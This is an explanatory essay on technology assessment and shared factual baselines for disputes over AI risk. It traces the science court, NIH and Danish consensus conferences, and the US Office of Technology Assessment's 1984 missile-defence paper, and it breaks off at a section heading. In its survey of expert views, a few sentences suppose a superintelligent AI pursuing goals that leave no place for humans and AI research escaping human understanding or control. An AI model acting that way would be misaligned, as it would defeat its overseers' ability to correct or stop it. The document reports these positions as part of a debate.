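# Technology assessment and shared facts in disputes over AI risk

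## What a shared factual baseline is and how to tell whether one worked

Technology assessment is the organised study of what a technology can do and its likely effects, done to inform public decisions. The idea entered American politics in the 1960s, when members of Congress complained that they had to judge large technical programmes on the testimony of the scientists who had devised them and would spend the money. Several European parliaments later set up offices to do the same kind of work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the field's newest subjects.

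Technology assessment has no settled definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects many definitions and treats none as authoritative. When Congress set up an assessment office in 1972, it asked for early indications of technology's "probable beneficial and adverse impacts". Emilio Daddario, a congressman who had introduced a bill for a Technology Assessment Board in 1967, was more exact. He wanted assessors to look for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, and to concentrate on those they could predict with a useful degree of probability. Slow changes in people's values and attitudes mostly fell outside the task. Daddario wrote that assessment was "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment".

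A technology assessment can give opposing parties a shared factual baseline, which is a written set of findings, with stated uncertainty, that they all accept as the starting point for their dispute. If the document gives figures without their uncertainty, a single contrary study can make the whole document look refuted. A document that only one side cites is advocacy for that side, however sound its science. Acceptance by both sides does not make the findings true, since both can be mistaken.

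A baseline is different from a compromise, a majority vote among experts or a policy recommendation. Suppose a trade union expects a new machine to remove 100,000 jobs and the manufacturer expects it to remove 10,000. A compromise would put the figure at 55,000, which nobody's evidence supports. A baseline might put it between 90,000 and 110,000, in which case the manufacturer was wrong. If seven of ten economists side with the union, the vote is some evidence about the jobs, but it doesn't give their reasons, and the three dissenters can fairly say that their colleagues outvoted them without answering their arguments. A recommendation, such as taxing the machine or retraining the workers, requires a judgement beyond the job estimate about who should bear the cost.

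The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, keeps to the factual side of this line. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report, *International AI safety report 2026*. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. However careful the synthesis is, it becomes a shared baseline only if opposing parties accept its findings.

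The concept closest to a shared factual baseline is joint fact-finding, in which people with a stake in a question help produce the knowledge about it. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends this method to conservation scientists. Joint fact-finding is one way to make a baseline, but outsiders whom both sides trust could also make one.

### What people dispute about AI risk

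Prominent AI researchers differ dramatically on how much risk AI carries, according to the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Much of the argument concerns misuse, loss of control, the speed of progress and effects on work. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) catalogues the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many AI researchers and executives. Most of the positions below come from that catalogue.

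People concerned about misuse fear that AI will help people attack computer systems, build biological weapons or manipulate the public. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk, answers that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI the way a filter blocks spam.

Some people fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will pursue goals that have no place for humans. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine, and adds that extinction allows no second attempt. Sceptics reply that AI systems come from engineering rather than evolution, so they lack the drives that would lead them to harm us. Some also saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

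The dispute over how fast AI will advance has intensified. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies building the most advanced AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. LeCun instead expects AI to become more capable gradually, with time to fix faults along the way. On jobs, optimists hold that automation has always moved people into new work and will do so again. Some pessimists think the gains will go to a few people. Others think the precedent of past automation won't hold because AI will take over thinking itself.

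Scepticism can also be about priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and called many predictions about its capabilities speculative. Someone can hold that view without claiming that the predictions are false.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. Forecasts and causal claims both concern what would happen under some condition, so we can treat them as one type, leaving four kinds of disagreement.

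In a disagreement over definitions, people use the same word to mean different things. Yampolskiy uses "control" to mean a guarantee that holds forever. Someone who uses it to mean the ability to correct faults as they appear could share all of Yampolskiy's factual beliefs and still call the control problem solvable. The remedy is to translate each side's claims into the other's terms.

Some disagreements are about present facts, such as how often current systems fail at a given task or how many firms use them. Better data can end these disagreements, at least between people who trust the data.

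Disagreements over causes and forecasts are harder to settle. According to an analysis by Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover if one failed catastrophically. Research and critical tests can narrow a causal dispute now, but a dispute over a forecast mostly has to wait for events, which is a problem if the event is a catastrophe.

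People who expect the same things to happen can still disagree over values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree partly about cause and effect, such as whether the losses will correct themselves. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people it harms. Negotiation might resolve this second disagreement, but labour statistics will not.

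Speakers seldom state all their premises. In the podcast corpus, about 43 per cent of evaluative premises and 40 per cent of definitional ones were unstated, compared with 9 per cent of factual ones. Anyone analysing an argument therefore has to supply the missing premises, and may supply the wrong ones. Koçak and colleagues also found that opposing sides seldom disagree about present facts. If this holds beyond one podcast, it limits how much a record of present facts can help with this dispute.

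### A worked example

Take the claim that frontier AI development should be slowed. It sounds like a single proposition, and people line up for and against it as if it were. It rests on at least these premises:

| Premise | Kind | Could an assessment settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Slowing" means slower progress than there would otherwise be, and not a halt | Definition | No, but assessors can choose a meaning and keep to it |
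| AI systems already do much of the research at the leading companies | Present fact | Yes, if the companies open their records |
| Nobody yet has the tools to check that all developers keep to an agreed pace | Present fact | Yes |
| Automated research will push progress beyond human understanding or control | Cause and forecast | Not now; assessors can give a range and say what evidence would shift it |
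| Extra time would produce better safeguards | Cause | In part, through research on safeguards |
| Rival companies and countries would keep to an agreement | Forecast | In part, from the record of past agreements |
| A smaller chance of catastrophe is worth a delay in cures and other benefits | Value | No |

The definition of "pacing" is still unsettled. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the positions people took that September. Altman supported "pacing" and insisted that it did not mean stopping. He said progress would stay rapid, only slower than it could be. In the same weeks, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* does not call for a slowdown now. Its signatories ask the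 US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need, so someone who thinks a slowdown unwise today could sign it without contradiction.

The table also shows why opponents of a slowdown need not agree with one another, since rejecting any one premise is enough to reject the conclusion. An expert told CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Someone who shares that view may fear AI as much as the signatories do and still think a slowdown is hopeless. Sceptics like LeCun instead reject the claim about control, so a baseline that resolved one of these objections would not resolve the other.

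Even if assessors could settle every factual, causal and predictive line, the conclusion would not follow without the last row. Assessors who recommended a slowdown would have to supply that row on their own authority, and their report would no longer be a baseline. They can also do this less visibly by writing that "the risk is unacceptable", which looks like a finding but combines a forecast about the size of the risk with a value judgement about how much risk people should bear.

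### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Sorting the premises shows what an assessment could settle, but not why people heed some assessments and ignore others that are just as careful. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) give the standard explanation in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They studied water management on the US Great Plains, forecasts of the El Niño weather pattern, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries, and they argue that information influences decisions when it has enough salience, credibility and legitimacy.

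Salience is relevance to the choice someone faces. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, and needs to know before planting. Credibility is scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most people cannot check this, so they judge by who took part and which organisations have been right before. Legitimacy means that the process was fair, in that it was unbiased and took account of the concerns of the people affected.

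All three are judgements, and different audiences may judge the same work differently. State officials may find a state geological survey's study of an aquifer credible because they know that its geologists are good and that peers have reviewed the work, while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists "don't understand the specific conditions here".

An assessment can fail if it seriously lacks one of these qualities, even if it is strong in the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. Its intended readers, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard in its early years to be credible, using peer review and vetting participants. But it lacked legitimacy with participants from developing countries, who began to ask why so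 few of their scientists were involved.

Raising one of the three qualities can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but the science starts to look political. If scientists exclude officials to protect their credibility, they risk answering questions that no official has. Wider participation can make a process fairer but leave its subject too vague to be useful to one of its audiences. The follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argued that efforts are more likely to work when they raise all three qualities at once. But Erica Goldman, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), draws attention to the article's finding that most efforts to raise one quality succeed at the expense of the others.

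The conflict can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect depletion. Federal and university scientists built the model under peer review, and a local district manager and an extension agent who advised the area's farmers mediated between them. Cash and colleagues judge that this arrangement reached an adequate level of all three, but they say they have found no general formula. The parties in Nebraska also all drew on one aquifer whose level they could measure, which gave them much more common ground than people have when they argue about superintelligence.

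### Three questions to put to any attempt

Influence on decisions is only one thing a baseline might achieve. To judge whether one worked, it helps to ask:

- Did the rival parties accept the findings?
- Did the range of factual claims narrow?
- Did decisions use the result?

The parties have accepted a baseline if they later argue from its findings rather than continue to dispute them. Polite statements on publication day are weak evidence of acceptance, which credibility and legitimacy both affect. Checking whether claims narrowed requires a record of what each side said before and after, and such records are often missing. Narrowing is also not always a good sign, because two sides can converge on an error, and an honest assessment might widen the range if both were overconfident. Whether the findings are used depends heavily on their salience. Use is easy to overstate because officials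 often cite documents to support decisions they have already made. The better test is whether they would have decided differently without the findings, which is usually hard to know.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A county wants to use a new de-icing salt on its roads. Anglers say the salt kills 40 per cent of the trout eggs downstream, while the highway department says it kills none. The county asks three scientists, who report that the salt kills 2 to 5 per cent of the eggs in an ordinary winter and that they have too little data to draw any conclusion about a severe one.

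Suppose both sides accept the report and keep their claims within its range, but the council signed a five-year contract for the salt a month earlier, and nobody reopens it. The parties accepted the findings and narrowed their claims, but neither change affected the decision.

Now suppose that one of the scientists once worked for the salt's manufacturer, so the anglers reject the report and keep saying 40 per cent. The council still uses the report's figures to limit how much salt the trucks may spread. The findings shaped the decision but did not narrow the dispute, and people now also argue about the scientist.

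Or suppose the scientists are timid and write only that losses depend on the dose and the weather. Both sides readily accept this because it contradicts neither of them, and the council quotes it in the preamble to its decision. They still disagree about the size of the losses, which the anglers put at 40 per cent and the highway department at zero.

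## The science court and the medical consensus panel, 1967 to 1983

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a much stricter process than the one in the salt example, where the county picked three scientists and waited for their report. His process was for "mixed decisions", which have a scientific part and a moral or political part, and which governments often have to make before scientists agree. Governments usually relied on advisory committees for the science, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members had often made up their minds already and that the public could not hold them to account. As Jurs recounts in *Science Court* (2010), he proposed separating the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separating the judges from the advocates, and publishing the results.

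The idea attracted little attention until Kantrowitz published a fuller version in 1975, with cross-examination and a standing group of scientific judges. By then the sociologist Allan Mazur had arrived at much the same scheme after studying the disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation, in which he thought the experts failed to address each other's arguments. In 1976 both men sat on a task force that the Ford administration set up to work out the details, with Kantrowitz as chair. The name "science court" came from a journalist, and Kantrowitz never liked it.

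### How the court would have worked

Jurs and Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, describe the task force's procedure, which ran roughly like this:

1. Government agencies suggest topics, and people outside the agencies choose among them. An agency with a stake in the dispute may not pay for the hearing.
2. The court advertises for a "case manager" for each side, usually an interest group with the necessary expertise, and selects them much as a government selects contractors.
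3. Scientific societies help to find judges, who are able scientists from neighbouring fields with no obvious connection to the dispute. Both case managers can examine the names for prejudice.
4. Each case manager reduces its case to written statements of scientific fact. The other side accepts or challenges each one.
5. A referee tries to mediate the challenged statements.
6. Any statements still in dispute go to a hearing, where each side can cross-examine the other.
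7. The judges publish the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and the points on which the evidence supports no finding.

The judges could rule on factual questions, such as how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but not on policy questions, such as how many cancers a community should accept in return for electricity.

The procedure's fourth and fifth steps produce a list of facts that both sides have accepted, which is already a shared factual baseline. The last step adds rulings, which the losing side may not accept. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, considers the list of agreed facts the task force's most important addition.

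About 250 people discussed the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter became president that month, the new White House had other priorities, and the full federal trial never took place. Kantrowitz later complained that neither politicians nor scientists wanted "an institution that might not be easy to control".

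### The Minnesota power line

A state governor made the best-known attempt to use the science court. Two utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways, where it would be "unsightly", and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities drew routes diagonally across farmers' fields. The farmers fought the line at hearings and in court, then turned to more confrontational methods, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020).

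Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978) reports that his staff divided the dispute into three issues: compensation, whether the utilities had followed the law in siting the line, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature should deal with the first two. In March 1977 Perpich publicly proposed a science court for health and safety, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

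The utilities agreed to a court on those terms. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed, where else it could go, the use of eminent domain (the power to take private land for public purposes), and the effect on farming. They wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met. Articles in a December 1977 edition of the protesters' own newsletter, which survives in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, had called for a halt to construction and a "science court" evaluation.

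Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the farmers and concluded that health was not their main grievance. The farmers raised it partly because environmental impact statements gave them a chance to, and partly because an uncertain threat to health helps people organise a protest. They were angriest about losing land without their consent, to meet a need they doubted. Casper was not neutral, as he ran for lieutenant governor on a campaign built around the power line. Perpich's assistant Ronnie Brooks maintained that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced". Both accounts could be right, because people do not always voice the grievance that matters most to them.

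Kantrowitz replied that a court could have taken up the wider subjects as long as it ruled only on the facts. For example, scientists could have addressed the need for the power line by estimating future demand for electricity, without saying whether that demand justified taking farmland. He also thought Perpich lacked the power to make people take part.

He contrasted Minnesota with a trial that the Department of Energy's predecessor had run in spring 1977 to evaluate eleven alternative fusion reactor designs. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for flaws, and a panel scored it on the physics, the technology and its merits as a reactor. James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased. Some critics had not taken the job seriously, but others accepted a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. The agency could dictate the procedure because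 it controlled the research programme. This made the trial a much easier test than Minnesota, where the parties had no common employer or funder and one side stood to lose its land.

### Can a procedure separate facts from values?

Mazur argues that critics set the standard for separating facts from values too high. Every statement of fact may carry some values, but a court only has to remove those that divide the parties. If both sides agree that cancer is bad, that value can stay in the statement "this chemical causes cancer" without favouring either side.

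Mazur tested the idea on a dispute over transmission lines in New York State. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the dispute in detail. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker had warned that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people. Acting as referee, Mazur asked them for a list of factual claims and sent it to four experts on the other side. One claim was that no likely biological effect of the fields "can be shown to be nonhazardous". The experts objected that nobody could refute this, because that would require proving that no hazard of any kind exists.

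Marino and Becker rewrote the list to claim that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function. They named measurements for each, so a study could show the claims to be false. Two of the experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested further changes, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also removed one dispute, because Marino and Becker had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could have no biological effects, and the expert denied holding that view.

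This is good evidence that a referee can turn slogans into testable claims, though it comes from a single exchange of letters, and two of the three people who wrote it up were parties to the dispute. The next step, a debate in a science court, failed because the experts who thought the lines safe would not take part. One of them feared that a public hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. In every later trial, Mazur likewise saw that the side winning the policy fight had to be pushed into a hearing that the losing side wanted.

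Kantrowitz ran a few informal hearings at universities, on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Mazur reports that opponents disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected, and that the remaining disagreements were always due to missing data. Mazur concluded that a science court does not need judges. If they would nearly always have to rule that nobody knows yet, a referee and lists of the agreed and disputed facts are enough.

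Dropping the judges would remove several of the objections that Jurs collects. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the court as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science, and others feared that researchers with minority views would lose their funding after an adverse ruling. Richard Talbott doubted that suitable judges existed, since anyone competent to understand a dispute would probably already have firm views about it. Kantrowitz proposed recruiting judges from neighbouring fields. To address the concern about authority, he insisted that the court make no policy recommendations, and he relied on publication to keep the judges accountable.

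Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, objected that adversarial hearings are designed to be fair to the parties rather than to find the truth. Kantrowitz valued cross-examination because it exposes the weak points in an opponent's case. The fusion trial gives Kantrowitz some support, since Decker thought the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers. But they were colleagues in one field, and a party has much more to gain from stubborn advocacy when it could lose its land or its power line.

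Casper argued that choosing which questions are significant already involves political judgement, an objection that applies even to a science court without judges. The Minnesota case supports him, because the governor confined the court to health and so kept the farmers' strongest complaint out of the hearing. Kantrowitz's willingness to widen the agenda helps, but someone still has to decide what to include.

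The other objection concerns how much evidence is enough. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, uses the example of chemicals that may cause cancer. By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 per cent of the time. This guards against false alarms, but a public health agency may worry more about missing a real hazard. Changing the threshold can turn a negative study into a positive one with the same data, so the factual finding depends partly on a value judgement. Judges could avoid that judgement by reporting only the raw results, such as the number of tumours in each group of animals, but Cranor thinks such a report would be nearly useless to anyone but specialists. A baseline that gives a range and explains what each threshold would imply seems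 a reasonable solution, though readers would find it harder to use than a verdict.

The science court has a thin record on the three questions. No parties to a public dispute received a ruling, so none accepted or rejected one. Factual claims narrowed in Mazur's exchange and, by his account, in the university hearings. The fusion trial informed a real decision, but one inside a single agency. Kantrowitz also claimed success for a court that never met. In early 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed a science court on routine breast X-rays, and later reported that the mere possibility of one had led the medical societies to agree on guidelines.

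### The medical consensus panels

In September 1977, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held the first consensus development conference, which was also about breast cancer detection. Members of Congress had complained that expensive technologies, such as coronary bypass surgery, were coming into use without adequate study. According to Jacoby, NIH director Donald Fredrickson took the science court as his model.

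NIH tried to separate questions of fact from questions of value by giving them to different institutions. Perry, who headed the study behind the programme, explains in *Consensus Development* (1988) that NIH would seek a "technical consensus" on whether a treatment was safe and effective. A second body, which Congress created in 1978, would then consider cost, law and ethics.

Baratz describes the procedure in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*. A planning committee drafted four to six questions that scientific data could answer, and avoided topics on which the outcome would depend mainly on panellists' value judgements. It nominated a panel of researchers, clinicians, statisticians and members of the public, and staff checked that no nominee had published a position on the topic. For a day and a half the panel heard experts present evidence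 and take questions. It then drafted a statement in private, sometimes working into the early hours, and on the third morning the chair read it to the audience for comment. "Consensus" meant the opinion of most of those concerned and did not require unanimity.

NIH left out the opposing case managers and the cross-examination, and it chose the topics and sponsored the conferences itself. Jacoby blames these choices for much of what went wrong. Opponents had too little chance to make their case at the 1984 conference on lowering cholesterol and the 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer, and some chairs were doing research on the topic under review. A 1992 panel endorsed keyhole gallbladder surgery as largely safe when a competent surgeon performs it, but gave no guidance on how to find one. Its report resembles the timid one in the salt example, which everybody could accept because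 it settled so little.

Acceptance among doctors was uneven. Some feared that the statements would become regulations and force them into "cookbook therapy". The head of the American College of Surgeons suggested a boycott, and one medical society threatened to sue. Perry says that the consequences they feared never happened.

It is hard to tell whether the panels narrowed disagreement, because some met after doctors had made up their minds. The 1979 and 1980 breast cancer conferences considered procedures, such as radical mastectomy, that clinicians had already discredited, so doctors' later agreement with those panels is not evidence that the panels influenced them.

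The conferences had mixed effects on medical practice. Baratz summarises a study by Kanouse and colleagues (1989) of what physicians knew, thought and did after eight early conferences. The 1980 conference on caesarean births succeeded in reaching them because it addressed a part of their work that already troubled them and brought together scattered evidence, while other conferences were less successful. Perry likewise judges that some conferences changed physicians' behaviour and others apparently had no effect.

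The 1983 conference on liver transplants had the clearest influence on a government decision. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, needed to know whether to pay for the operation, and decided to do so soon after the panel reported. Jacoby links the decision directly to the panel, and credits early analysis of the evidence and good representation of both sides. But the conference also broke the consensus programme's own rules for choosing topics. NIH staff had described the operation in 1980 as largely experimental, and Baratz cites Markle and Chubin's account that press coverage and pressure from Congress forced the subject onto the agenda. The panel was useful because Medicare had a decision to make, even though the science was less ready than NIH would have liked.

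The programme issued more than 160 statements before NIH retired it in 2013, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. Few other organisations reviewed medical evidence when the programme began. By the end many did, according to slides from the American College of Epidemiology (2014), so NIH no longer needed to fill the gap.

### Denmark borrows the medical form

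The Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute held their first consensus conference in November 1983, again on the early detection of breast cancer. One aim was to find out whether the American method would suit a country with no long tradition of public hearings. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes a familiar three-day format of expert papers, questions and overnight drafting.

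The organisers changed who asked the questions and who made the final decision. Journalists, politicians and patients' representatives sat on the panel with doctors and academics. On the last morning the panel would correct factual errors in its statement, but the experts could not change its conclusions. The statement also had a different audience. In *Consensus Conferences in Different Countries*, Buch Andreasen (1988) contrasts countries where medical experts ran the conferences to improve clinical practice with those where the conferences addressed the public and political decision-makers. She regards the Danish version as a potentially powerful influence on decisions.

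The first panel used its independence to disagree with the experts at the conference. It found no evidence that general screening by mammography (breast X-rays) was effective and would not recommend it. The experts were dissatisfied with the statement, so the conference did not produce a shared baseline on this point. When Jorgensen wrote, Sweden had introduced general screening but Denmark still had not. Jorgensen believes the conferences had some effect, but nobody had formally evaluated them, and many other things influence a health service. Other Danish organisers soon used the format outside medicine, and for some conferences they replaced the mixed panel with ordinary citizens.

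## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put twelve of its own members in charge. The science court and the NIH panels, by contrast, were designed to keep elected politicians out of the fact-finding.

Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. Emilio Daddario had been more concerned with technology's side effects. But people in industry suspected that assessment meant regulation, and some called it "technology arrestment". As Kunkle explains in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), Daddario and his allies responded by presenting the office as a source of information with no power over anyone.

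Some members of Congress still worried about who would control the office. The original bill let the president appoint four people to the governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the officials a president could influence and concluded that the president would have seven votes to Congress's four. He proposed a board of only members of Congress. The House agreed and passed the bill 256 to 118, with Democrats heavily in favour and Republicans almost evenly divided. After negotiations with the Senate, the board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who had no vote.

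Scientists got an advisory council instead. Ten outside members sat on it with the heads of Congress's audit and research agencies. Supporters had hoped the council would help choose subjects for study, but the board soon bypassed it. When Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted a study of generic drugs, the board went ahead without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

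The office was always small. According to the Congressional Research Service, its annual funding rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 the law capped its staff at 143 employees. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

### From a request to a published assessment

Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a full OTA assessment, and chairs usually asked jointly with the senior member of the other party. For example, two committees, one in each house, requested the 1985 assessment of missile defence. OTA's staff often encouraged these requests. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who said that the staff did not "just sit around and wait for the phone to ring".

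The staff then checked that interest was broad and bipartisan, identified the groups with a stake in the answer, and wrote a proposal. The board approved the missile defence proposal in March 1984. Board meetings averaged less than an hour because the staff had usually settled any differences with members' aides beforehand.

OTA then appointed an advisory panel, in this case with 21 members, including executives from three aerospace companies, physicists from the weapons laboratories, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary. A panel usually met three times to criticise the work in progress. Unlike the NIH panels, which had to write a joint statement, OTA's panellists were not asked to agree. OTA took sole responsibility for the text, so it could appoint people who would never have signed the same document.

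A small project team wrote each report, drawing on papers from outside contractors and on workshops, such as one in December 1984 on Soviet military doctrine. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director had to send the board a memo listing the main criticisms and OTA's answers. The board usually took about two weeks to review a report, and OTA published nothing until the board agreed. According to Warner, a full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average.

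OTA's finished reports set out options without recommending one. Its 1988 report on missile defence, for example, gave Congress five options, from accepting the Pentagon's deployment plan to returning to a smaller research programme. Representative George Brown, a member of OTA's board, thought that presenting every view was "both a strength and a weakness", and wanted OTA to be free to name the best policy.

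OTA could also publish shorter background papers without the board's approval, and the director could spend up to $30,000 on each without asking. This exception caused most of the trouble in 1984.

### How the office lost trust and regained it

Many Republicans in the 1970s suspected that OTA existed to further Kennedy's ambitions. Representative Marjorie Holt left the board in 1977, complaining that he dominated the office. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists says that board members had their own aides working inside OTA, and that Congress cut its budget.

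Daddario, the first director, resigned in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* quotes his explanation that he had always planned to leave once the first phase was over. His successor, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities and tried to bring ideas to Congress without waiting for requests. The board disliked this, and Peterson left after about a year.

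John Gibbons, a physicist, took over OTA in 1979 and stayed for 14 years. Goldman attributes the agency's recovery to the board no longer involving itself in hiring and in choosing panels. Kunkle puts more weight on Gibbons's willingness to follow the wishes of the congressional committees, which he surveyed every year to find out what they needed. The two accounts are compatible, since Congress could still control the questions without controlling who answered them. Barry Casper had objected that choosing a science court's questions is already a political act, and OTA's arrangement at least left that choice to elected politicians of both parties.

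In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, reported that members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible". The project's explanation, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), was that OTA avoided firm stands on policy.

### Assessing a weapon that did not exist

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called "Star Wars". A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union banned most defences of this kind. The Department of Defense asked more than 50 scientists and engineers whether the goal was feasible and published their work in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). Congress was again being asked to judge a programme by relying on the people who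 would run it.

OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked for the office. Most of the proposed weapons, such as space lasers, were only ideas on paper, as Carter explained in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), so he could not test them. He reasoned instead from features that were unlikely to change, whatever designs the engineers produced.

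His treatment of the boost phase, when a missile's engines are firing, is a good example. A missile is an attractive target then because it gives off enormous heat and has not yet released its warheads. For a rocket like the American MX, this phase lasts three minutes and ends about 200 kilometres up. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a rocket of about the same size could burn out in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25 per cent less payload. Some beam weapons cannot reach that far down into the atmosphere. So the Soviet Union could cut the defender's time by two-thirds for a modest loss of payload, and could do so after seeing what the United States had built.

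Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence of American society was too remote to be the basis of national policy. Apart from the problem of countermeasures, a missile shield would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or a bomb in a packing crate. He was much more guarded about imperfect defences. A system that protected only missile silos might discourage a Soviet first strike, but its value depended on disputed theories of nuclear war. The administration had also not said clearly which goal it was pursuing, so there was no standard for judging the technology.

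Most of the paper keeps technical judgements separate from strategic ones, but its main conclusion moves from a forecast to advice about national policy. OTA's rule against recommendations was meant to prevent this, and the advice probably made it easier for opponents to treat the paper as political.

Carter had full access to classified material but thought he could give an adequate picture without it. The physics was well known, and the designs were still too vague for secret details to matter.

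### The Pentagon asks OTA to withdraw the paper

Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, wanted the paper in time for a hearing on 25 April 1984. OTA sent it to the board two days before the hearing. The board had not approved the paper, and the cost, $29,700, was low enough that it did not need the board's approval either. Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing, and many people took Carter's conclusions for OTA's official verdict.

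On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon alleged "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired air force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former Pentagon official. All three supported the paper, and OTA refused to withdraw it.

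Warner objects that none of the three was sympathetic to SDI. He does not mention a further problem, that Carter's acknowledgements thank Kent for help with the research. The critics were not neutral either, since they included the SDI office's own study team. A science court would have let both sides check the judges for prejudice, whereas here each side chose its own.

The critics also accused OTA of revealing secrets. According to Warner, an Army official who read a draft told Carter that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and OTA never asked those offices to clear it. A senator asked the FBI to investigate, but it did not. Kunkle concludes that the charges did not hold up. Even so, OTA's advisory council told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the paper, and OTA and the Pentagon began to draft a common clearance procedure.

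### The 1985 and 1988 reports

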